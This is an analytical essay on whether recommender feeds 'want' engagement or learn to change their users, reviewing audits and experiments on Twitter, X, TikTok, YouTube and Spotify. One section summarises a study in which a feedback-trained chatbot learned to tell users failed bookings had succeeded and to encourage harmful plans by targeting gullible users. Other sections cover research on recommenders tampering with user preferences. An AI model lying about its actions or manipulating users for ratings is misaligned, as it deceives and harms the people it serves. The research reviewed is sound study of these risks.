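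Governments could also intervene. Another critic noted that a few large powers dominate the world economy and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their own AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger, these powers would have both the motive and the means to stop it. This is an objection to the story's ending, and it leaves open whether companies could resist the pressure without government help.

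The savings example is probably too slow for a feed, because users can leave an app without waiting for a rival's investments to compound. If a calmer feed made an extra 1% of an app's users leave for a rival each month, the app would lose 11% of its users in a year and 45% in five years. If the calmer feed made no difference to whether people stayed, competition would not select against it. The strength of this selection has to be estimated from evidence about real platforms, and "competition made them do it" is not informative until someone has at least done that.

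### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British management consultant Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" seems to offer a shortcut. By this slogan, if a feed makes people angry, making them angry is its purpose, whatever the company says. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer describes needing spare parts for his car, which the manufacturer moves slowly between repair shops. He speculates that for the manufacturer this may be a system for tying up less money in parts, but for the customer it is a system for not supplying them. Beer took such examples to show that the observer attributes a purpose to the system.

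In April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander called the slogan obviously false. A cancer hospital may cure only two thirds of its patients, but that isn't its purpose. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to transport people.

Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, turns this into an argument about prediction. If someone offers the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, the hospital will eventually adopt it. If someone proposes driving a good doctor back to drink to stop the cure rate from rising from 66% to 70%, the hospital will fire that person. "It wants to cure as many patients as it can" predicts both reactions, while "it wants to cure 66%" predicts neither, even though 66% is the hospital's actual cure rate.

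This is essentially the adaptation test. Taken literally, the slogan fails it, because a purpose inferred from results alone predicts no more than saying that a lectern desires to stay where it is. Okasha makes a related point about biological processes, whose actual behaviour leaves it very unclear which goal, if any, they are directed towards.

The best replies to Alexander appeal to more than a system's results. Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, distinguishes outcomes that a system cannot avoid from outcomes that its incentives produce. Cancer is hard to cure, so even a perfectly organised hospital would lose some patients, but a civil service that rewards caution could become faster by changing what it rewards. Reddy attributes goals to individuals and purposes to systems, and thinks it would be absurd to say that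 this civil service's purpose is rapid innovation, even if its staff sincerely have that goal.

Reddy's version is much more useful than the slogan because it rules something out. If a civil service started rewarding speed and stayed just as slow, its incentives would not have been the explanation. But we cannot tell from results alone whether incentives explain the slowness. Reddy says we should ideally infer a system's purpose from its internal organisation, which determines how it would behave in other environments, and treats past behaviour as a shortcut that works only when behaviour and organisation are closely linked. For a feed, we can often do better, because engineers can change a weight and see what happens.

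The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant offers another reply, based on the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes the effects someone intends from those they only accept. Sargeant asks whether the system would happily switch if it could do the good thing without the bad one, as the hospital would. Alexander finds this test interesting but wonders who "the system" is. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as well without paying its chief executive. The board, donors and junior staff might welcome the change, but the chief executive might not. Such a charity lacks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires, so we may have to attribute goals to the people in it instead.

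The problem is worse for a whole market. Some readers defended the slogan as a way to talk about outcomes that nobody wants, such as an arms race. Alexander agrees that such outcomes are important but finds it odd to say that two rival countries form a system whose purpose is an arms race. He gives the example of San Francisco, where some groups try to build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness continues. Treating all these groups as one system that wants homelessness would give a poorer understanding of the city than knowing what each group is trying to do.

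One reader offered a better reason to attribute a purpose to an undesigned system: it may adapt when people resist it and still produce the same result. Unlike the slogan, this claim about what would happen under changed conditions could turn out to be false. It is close to Critch's idea of a robust process.

### A change that every rival has to make

Sargeant's test can also help to separate a company's own goals from the effects of competition. A company that refuses to demote angry posts because this would reduce engagement by 1% may want engagement for its own sake, or it may prefer a calmer feed but fear losing users to its rivals. The free change and the costly one that Mark's engineers offered him cannot tell these apart, but a third offer can:

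| Offer | A company that wants engagement for its own sake | A company that wants a calmer feed but fears its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer angry posts, with no loss of engagement | Has no reason to refuse | Accepts |
| Fewer angry posts and 1% less engagement, for this company alone | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same change and the same loss for every rival too | Refuses | Accepts |

If competition explains the refusal, the company should accept a rule that also binds its competitors, and might even campaign for one. If it fights the rule as hard as it fought making the change alone, competition between feeds is a poor excuse for the refusal.

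The test is harder to apply than it appears from the table. A rule for social media would not bind television or video games, so a company might still fear losing its users' time to them. A large company might also support a rule because smaller rivals could not afford to comply, even if it did not care about a calmer feed.

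## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

Russell's explanation for a feed full of extreme posts is that the algorithm changes users to get more clicks later. The rival explanation, which predicts the same feed, is that the algorithm shows whatever gets the most clicks now, and people change as a side effect. Competition or company policy could also fill a feed with extreme posts without any model having learned to change anyone.

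An item that gets fewer clicks now but leads to more later can distinguish a system that counts only the current visit from one that plans ahead. Suppose a feed shows one item per visit. Item A gets a click with probability 0.30 and has no effect on the user. Item B gets a click with probability 0.20, but seeing it raises the user's click probability on each of the next nine visits from 0.30 to 0.40. A system that counts only the current visit picks A. Over ten visits, starting with A brings 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 expected clicks, and starting with B brings 0.20 + 9 × 0.40 = 3.8, so a system that plans ten visits ahead picks B.

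The idea for such a test comes from a forum discussion. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence of Russell's claim. A commenter, reallyeli, suggested offering an algorithm two pieces of content, one that users were likely to click and another that they were less likely to click but that would polarise those who did.

Another commenter, SamClarke, doubted that deployed models have goals at all, and thought that if changing users is a good way to reduce the training loss, it does not matter whether the model intends it. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word "intention" and asked whether training would still select a model that shows extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable. This is the adaptation test, applied to a model together with its training. reallyeli guessed that training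 would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term.

Planning ahead is a matter of degree. Reinforcement learning systems often use a discount factor, so that a click one visit later counts for, say, 0.9 of a click now, a click two visits later for 0.81, and so on. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, mention two earlier recommenders with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9. In the example, these would make different choices:

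| Discount factor | Value of starting with A | Value of starting with B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only this visit counts) | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.47 | A |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 2.41 | B |
| 1 (all ten visits count equally) | 3.00 | 3.80 | B |

Even a system that picks B may not be changing anyone's preferences. zdgroff gives the example of introducing someone to a new YouTube channel. The person may click on the channel's later videos because they now know it exists, not because their preferences have changed.

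### Incentives that training can hide

A company might train its models only on immediate results to avoid the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when this fails. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own inputs. For example, a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks could improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict.

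Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The incentive to drive users away is present whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others, but myopic training may hide it. Even if it is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which posts drive people away.

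In a complicated system, we often cannot tell whether an incentive was hidden from the learner or the learner wasn't good enough to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its penalty is its squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

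Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average total error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an average error of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on that number and none on the first. This learner fails the test because it lowers its total error by making one of its predictions worse.

Ordinary training passes the test. Each step adjusts the predictions in the direction that would have reduced the learner's latest error. By then the variance of the first number is fixed, so predicting 0.5 for the second number only adds to the error, and training pushes that prediction back towards 0.

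Population-based training can fail. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 benefits from its own earlier predictions, so it has a lower error when the method compares the learners, and the method copies it. Each learner still trains only on its current error. Failures were more common when the comparisons were more frequent and when the population was large, because a large population is more likely to contain such a learner.

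The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 now and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect, although always cooperating would earn it more in the long run. Agents with ordinary training defected, while population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

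Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in 10 of 30 runs, even though it counted only immediate rewards and involved no population. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−0.5), so cooperating can seem just as good. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result, but it means that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

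Companies do something similar to population-based training by hand. Suppose an operator trains several myopic rankers, gives each one its own group of users for a month, and launches the one with the most app opens. A ranker that happened to change its users so that they came back more often would have an advantage. The effect would probably be weak, because companies compare only a few versions at a time and do so rarely. But the launch process could still select for changing users, even if none of the rankers was trained to do so. In that case, the company's testing process would have learned to change users, rather than the ranker itself.

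### Simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click on, and the recommender uses its predictions to choose the top article. Users become more interested in the top article's topic, and those who like the article become more likely to return. The recommender therefore always changes its users to some extent, and the experiment tests whether population-based training makes it change them more.

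With population-based training, which compared 20 learners on their accuracy every ten steps, recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until only one type was left. More accurate recommenders might change users more just as a side effect, so the comparison should be between equally accurate recommenders. On that comparison, recommenders from population-based training still caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below.

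To fix this, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it causes. This largely solved the problem in the unit tests, but in the simulated recommender it made no significant difference to how much population-based training changed users. They suggest that as the users in different copies come to differ, the best recommendations in one copy may no longer be the best in another.

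In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. When their preferences pointed in some directions, they chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

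Both recommenders moved users towards the same region, but the one that planned ahead moved them much further. Carroll and colleagues also trained a planning recommender with an objective that penalised such shifts. They then calculated how much value the chosen items had according to different preferences:

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Planning | Planning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
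| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender achieved the highest engagement, but with items that had almost no value by users' initial standards. Since both recommenders faced the same kind of users, the difference between the first two columns is evidence that planning matters. Users' preferences also shifted in the myopic column, where the recommender had no incentive to shift them, so a shift alone does not show that a recommender is planning.

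In Carroll and colleagues' table, the penalty lowers engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the myopic recommender's level. They describe the drop as slight, though a company would not. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, which may not happen on every real platform.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that has to sacrifice clicks to change its users. It recommends 30 posts to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on centrist and right-wing posts with probability 0.1 each. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up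 to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

A recommender trained by Q-learning identified which side the user was on during roughly the first quarter of the recommendations. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side in the second quarter, and mostly posts from the user's own side in the second half. In that second quarter, it gave a strong left user posts with a click probability of 0.1 when posts with a probability of 0.4 were available, which is the same kind of sacrifice as choosing item B. It gave centrist posts to centrist users, who could not be polarised in the simulation. It used the same strategy on partisan users with click probabilities that it had not encountered in training.

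By their definition, a recommender "exploits" user tampering if it has learned a different policy from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. This is essentially reallyeli's question. The results for centrist users partly answer it, since the recommender did not make the sacrifice when doing so could not bring a later gain.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, so their simulation is better evidence of what an ideal learner would do than of what a large neural network would discover on a real platform. The incentive to tamper was also weak. A crude recommender that chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks per recommendation, earned rewards similar to the trained system's. They find this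 worrying because training consistently led to tampering even though a harmless policy was almost as good. The small difference also means that an operator in this position could have prevented the tampering with little loss of reward.

### Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

Training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives it an incentive to influence those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the answers with especially good or bad ratings.

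Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these simulated users liked being encouraged. The chatbot also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when its ticket-booking tool had failed.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users who came for therapy-like conversations would reward such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from character descriptions, such as being gullible, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish this chatbot from the original model.

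None of this required planning far ahead. Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the chatbot could get a good rating immediately by saying what the user wanted to hear. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, a result they attribute to unstable training.

The closest equivalent to item B was a set of conversations in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If the chatbot persuaded them to try it, they had a good experience and tended to rate its later answers more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

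Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples did little to prevent the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. After this filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but unexpectedly learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

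When the researchers blocked one way for the chatbot to get good ratings, another appeared. Talk of goals is supposed to predict this kind of behaviour, and "it wants good ratings" does predict it better than "it has a habit of lying about bookings". But the change happened during training, so the prediction is about the chatbot together with its training. A copy of the lying chatbot that was no longer being trained might have kept lying.

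Real people may be harder to influence than these simulated users. Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real people, which would have been costly and possibly unethical. This matters because a system's incentive to change users depends on how much it can change them. If item B raised later click probabilities only from 0.30 to 0.31, starting with it would bring 0.20 + 9 × 0.31 = 2.99 clicks over ten visits, so even the system that plans ahead would choose A. People's viewing habits may also be easier to change than their political opinions, so evidence that a feed has changed what people watch would not show that it can change those opinions.

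### How far ahead deployed systems look

Engineers at large companies have described most deployed recommenders as myopic. In a 2019 Google paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues write that practical systems largely predict a user's immediate response. Five years later, Maystre and colleagues at Spotify wrote that recommendation algorithms are "almost invariably trained to optimize short-term metrics". If so, Russell's explanation, at least as a claim about the trained model, would not fit most of the feeds people had in mind when they first discussed it.

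One of the first exceptions was on YouTube. Ie and colleagues replaced the ranker's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term value and tested the new ranker on a small share of users for three weeks. A video's long-term value was the engagement it brought now plus the predicted value of the user's next homepage visit, which in turn included the value of the visit after that. Users in the test engaged more per session than those who got the existing myopic ranker.

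This YouTube ranker had an incentive to choose videos like item B, whatever the reason for the later engagement. A video might have introduced someone to a good channel, put them in the mood for more videos, or changed what they liked. The researchers measured only engagement, so they could not tell which of these happened.

Meta has tested the idea on advertising. Systems that auction advertising slots typically consider only the immediate return, according to *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used reinforcement learning to favour recommendations with higher long-term engagement, and their version outperformed the existing one in a live test on a system with billions of users and impressions a day.

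Spotify has gone further and uses a long-term method in several parts of its app. To recommend a podcast that someone has never heard, the system calculates:

score = probability of trying the podcast × (1 + predicted number of days the user will return to it)

The prediction covers about 60 days. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of trying one podcast and would then return to it on one day, and has a 20% chance of trying another and would then return to it on five days. Counting the first day, the scores are 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.20 × 6 = 1.2, so Spotify recommends the podcast that the user is less likely to try.

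In a live test, Maystre and colleagues compared this method with one that maximised the chance of an immediate listen. Where the choice of method could affect the recommendation, fewer people tried the long-term method's podcast, but on average they spent 81% more time listening to it over 60 days. Spotify's system therefore makes the choice that the two-item test is meant to detect.

Engineers wrote the podcast recommender's long-term preference into its formula, so the preference does not come from a hidden incentive. The trained models only predict who will try a podcast and how often they will return. The formula credits a recommendation only for later visits to the same podcast. If a true-crime podcast turned someone into a predictable fan of the whole genre, the score would not count their listening to other podcasts. The system aims to create a listening habit, which is a change in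 the user's behaviour, but it has no direct incentive to make the user's tastes more predictable in general.

Maystre and colleagues restricted the method in this way partly because the effects of a single recommendation are hard to measure. They compare it to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In their illustrative experiments, a more general approach needed up to 120,000 times as much data. zdgroff had similarly expected random noise, and the larger gains from giving people what they already want, to swamp any benefit from making people more predictable. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, long-term training may reveal an incentive to change people's preferences that the system still cannot learn to pursue.

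Some newer systems also use reinforcement learning but do not necessarily plan far ahead. If the reward for Kuaishou's OneRec reflects only immediate reactions, training favors item B no more than it would in a myopic ranker. X's Phoenix only predicts how a user will react to a given post. At both companies, A/B tests that run long enough are a more likely source of long-term pressure than training is.

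### What outsiders have not been able to show

Researchers outside these companies usually have to infer what a recommender does from what its users do. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, examined whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their tastes. The study applied a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to a public dataset of about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

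For each category, such as thrillers, this measure identifies readers whose ratings indicate that their interest went from unusually high to unusually low, then adds up the interest they showed in between. A reader who rates many more books before the change shows has a higher barrier. Among the 50,626 readers whose preferences had changed by this definition, the barrier rose significantly over the two decades, even after Rystrøm accounted for how many books they had rated.

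The rise is only weak evidence for the theory that Amazon makes readers more predictable. The dataset contains ratings but not the recommendations readers saw, so the rise could also have come from changes in the books on sale or in who was rating them. The measure also leaves out everyone whose preferences never changed, including any readers whose preferences the recommender had kept from changing. Rystrøm acknowledges problems with both the sample and the measure.

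No outside study has yet shown that a deployed recommender chooses items because they will change its users' preferences. Audits can establish what a feed shows, and long experiments might establish that people change, but neither would explain why the recommender chose those items. In the live tests at YouTube and Spotify, the researchers knew exactly how their systems scored each item, but they measured how much people watched or listened, not whether users' preferences had changed.

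A platform could combine two tests. zdgroff proposed giving a recommender to only one of two groups, then putting both groups in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. The platform could run this test with a myopic ranker and a long-term one. If users of the long-term ranker became more predictable, engineers could then train another copy of it on simulated users whose preferences never change. If that copy recommended the same items, the change in real users would be a side effect. If it stopped recommending the items that had changed real users, Russell's explanation would be right about that ranker and its training process.

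## Whether a feed's behaviour follows its operator's metric

Outside researchers can compare what a platform's feed shows with what the company measures, though they cannot retrain its ranker on simulated users. If "the algorithm wants engagement" means that the company has made engagement its objective, the feed should favour whatever scores well on the company's metric, even where users would rather see something else. If the company changes the metric, the feed should shift towards whatever scores well on the new one.

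The most useful evidence comes from posts that people react to but say they do not want. Posts that people react to and are glad to see are weak evidence, because a feed that served its users' wishes would show those too. Researchers call what people say they want their stated preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want their revealed preferences.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

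Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for such posts on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, rated each one's tone and politics, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

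A user's feed may be angry only because they follow angry people. Comparing it with the same user's chronological feed largely rules out that explanation. The table gives the differences between the feeds in units of the standard deviation of the chronological tweets' ratings, which measures how much those ratings typically vary.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
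|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than 68% of the chronological ones (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations) but more welcome than only 52% of them (a difference of 0.06). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, the company's metric conflicted with what users wanted, and the feed followed the metric.

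Readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also more sadness, anxiety and anger, with anger up by 0.27. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find the versions that keep users, and pleasant feelings should bring users back. The company's broad goal of keeping its users was a worse basis for prediction here than its actual formula, which by April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet.

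The researchers also simulated a change of metric. From the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated, they picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's selection. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated preferences would presumably still include some hostility, because people say they want it. About half of the tweets available for the simulation had also come from Twitter's engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from all its tweets might get a different result.

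An audit like this can show which posts a ranking favours at one moment, but not whether the trained model, the company or its competitors are responsible, because all three explanations predicted the same feed in February 2023. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. And the algorithm partly shaped even the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

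Engagement can also differ from other things a company might measure. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind of item and enjoyed it more, but they were less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again. An operator would launch the first recommender if it judged by clicks and the second if it judged by intention to return, and saying that a feed "wants engagement" does not specify which measure is meant.

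Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The participants attributed this to feeds that put engagement before quality. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their wishes, so the interviews are evidence of how people explain the gap but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

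### Replies and values on X

A later audit offers a more specific explanation of the gap. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants ranked their own values using a psychological scale of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model then labelled the values that posts expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

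To compare the two, they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, so people mostly followed accounts that suited them. The correlation with what X promoted from those same accounts was −0.15. The researchers then compared users' values with the posts they reacted to:

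| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a correlation close to zero for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch is therefore well supported only for Democrats.

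Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts to disagree with them, and X's code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user leaves 93 likes and 7 replies. With a weight of 27, the replies contribute 189 of the 282 points, or 67%. A ranker that predicts this user accurately will therefore favour posts that start arguments, even though most of the user's reactions are likes.

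This explanation fits the formula well, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The analysis of participants' own reactions used 961 events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. A news summary from the university, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than the study by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, likes and reposts matched users' values quite well, and only replies did not.

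These results might mean that X's algorithm wants to upset Democrats, or that its formula simply rewards replies. The two explanations predict different outcomes if Democrats stopped replying to posts they hated. If the algorithm wants to upset them, they should keep seeing those posts, because the feed would still try to upset them. If the formula simply rewards replies, the posts should become rarer once the model has learned about the new habit. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because it only observed users' existing behaviour, but an experiment could do so by paying some users not to reply for a month.

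### A skew on TikTok that likes do not explain

Researchers can also audit a feed without real users. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, used automated accounts, known as sock puppets. Each week for 27 weeks before the election, they set up 21 phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most of the accounts spent one day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of the 567 attempts, 323 succeeded and produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

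Accounts that had watched Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts that had watched Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts. Most of this difference came from attacks. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

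If TikTok's feed follows an engagement metric, the popularity of videos might explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what the accounts would have seen if public counts, such as likes, comments, plays and followers, had determined the recommendations. These models predicted a much smaller skew than the accounts actually saw.

That counts against an explanation based on public engagement, but TikTok's metric includes things outsiders can't see. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that the company's algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video, as well as whether they would like it or comment. If anti-Democratic videos held people's attention unusually well, a feed built to raise watch time would favour them, and like counts might not show it. The supply of videos could also have differed between the parties.

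The experiment's design may have added to the difference. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels used to train the accounts belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have placed the two sets of accounts among different kinds of viewers. The accounts also watched the first ten seconds of every recommended video (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). A real Democrat could have swiped past an attack on the party after one second, and TikTok might then have stopped showing such videos.

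Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent". To support the claim that TikTok wanted to help Republicans, we would need evidence that it promoted these videos even when they lost viewers. TikTok's engineers could look for this in their records of watch time, but outside auditors can't.

### "It wants to radicalise you"

In the years after the 2016 election, people often said that YouTube's recommender was trying to radicalise its users. If this were a useful description, people who followed its recommendations should see more extreme videos than they would have chosen themselves. The videos should also become more extreme the longer people follow the recommendations, in the direction of each viewer's own politics.

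Some evidence suggests that a feed's behaviour follows its operator's metric. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports a large audit in which recommendations matched users' ideology and became progressively more extreme, especially for right-leaning users. But an audit that only follows recommendations does not establish what users would have watched without them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to fill this gap. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large panel, oversampling those who watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The others chose only from YouTube's recommendations: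 one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It did not grow over the 60 videos, although gradual radicalisation by the recommender should have changed it. In a further experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar, though a few stayed on the homepage longer.

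"It wants to radicalise you" predicts the opposite of these results. It would be just as wrong to conclude that YouTube wants to moderate people, because any recommender that mixes in popular videos will look moderate next to someone who watches mostly far-right ones. The design measures the effect of following recommendations compared with a person's own choices, but earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also ran the bots through several months of viewing in two or three days, and the recommender might respond differently at a normal pace.

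Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, used real accounts to separate YouTube's recommendations from users' choices. In autumn 2020, 1,639 American users logged in to YouTube and started from one of 24 assigned videos. Some clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second one.

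Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose what to click, but not under the fixed rules. The current video was the best predictor of the next recommendations, and the two most recent videos mattered more than anything before them. Over a session, the recommendations became narrower and moved towards moderately conservative content for both Democrats and Republicans.

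A recommender that was radicalising Democrats should have moved them to the left, but Brown and colleagues found a drift towards conservative videos. The rule "recommend videos similar to the one being watched" predicts their results much better and involves no goal, although it doesn't explain the drift. The study covered only one session per person, and its volunteers were not a representative sample, so the results do not rule out slower changes or rare cases.

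A feed that becomes steadily more extreme radicalises people only if its videos change their minds. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, using a copy of YouTube's interface on which they controlled the recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, they chose up to five videos, one after another. After each one, a "slanted" recommender offered three videos with the same viewpoint and one with the opposing viewpoint, while a "balanced" recommender offered two of each. In the other experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

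The slanted recommender changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but Liu and colleagues found no substantial effect on political attitudes. This is evidence about viewers rather than YouTube's goal, because the researchers chose the slant themselves. It weakens the claim that changing people's politics is an easy way to gain clicks, at least within half an hour. The researchers say their design cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small group of vulnerable people.

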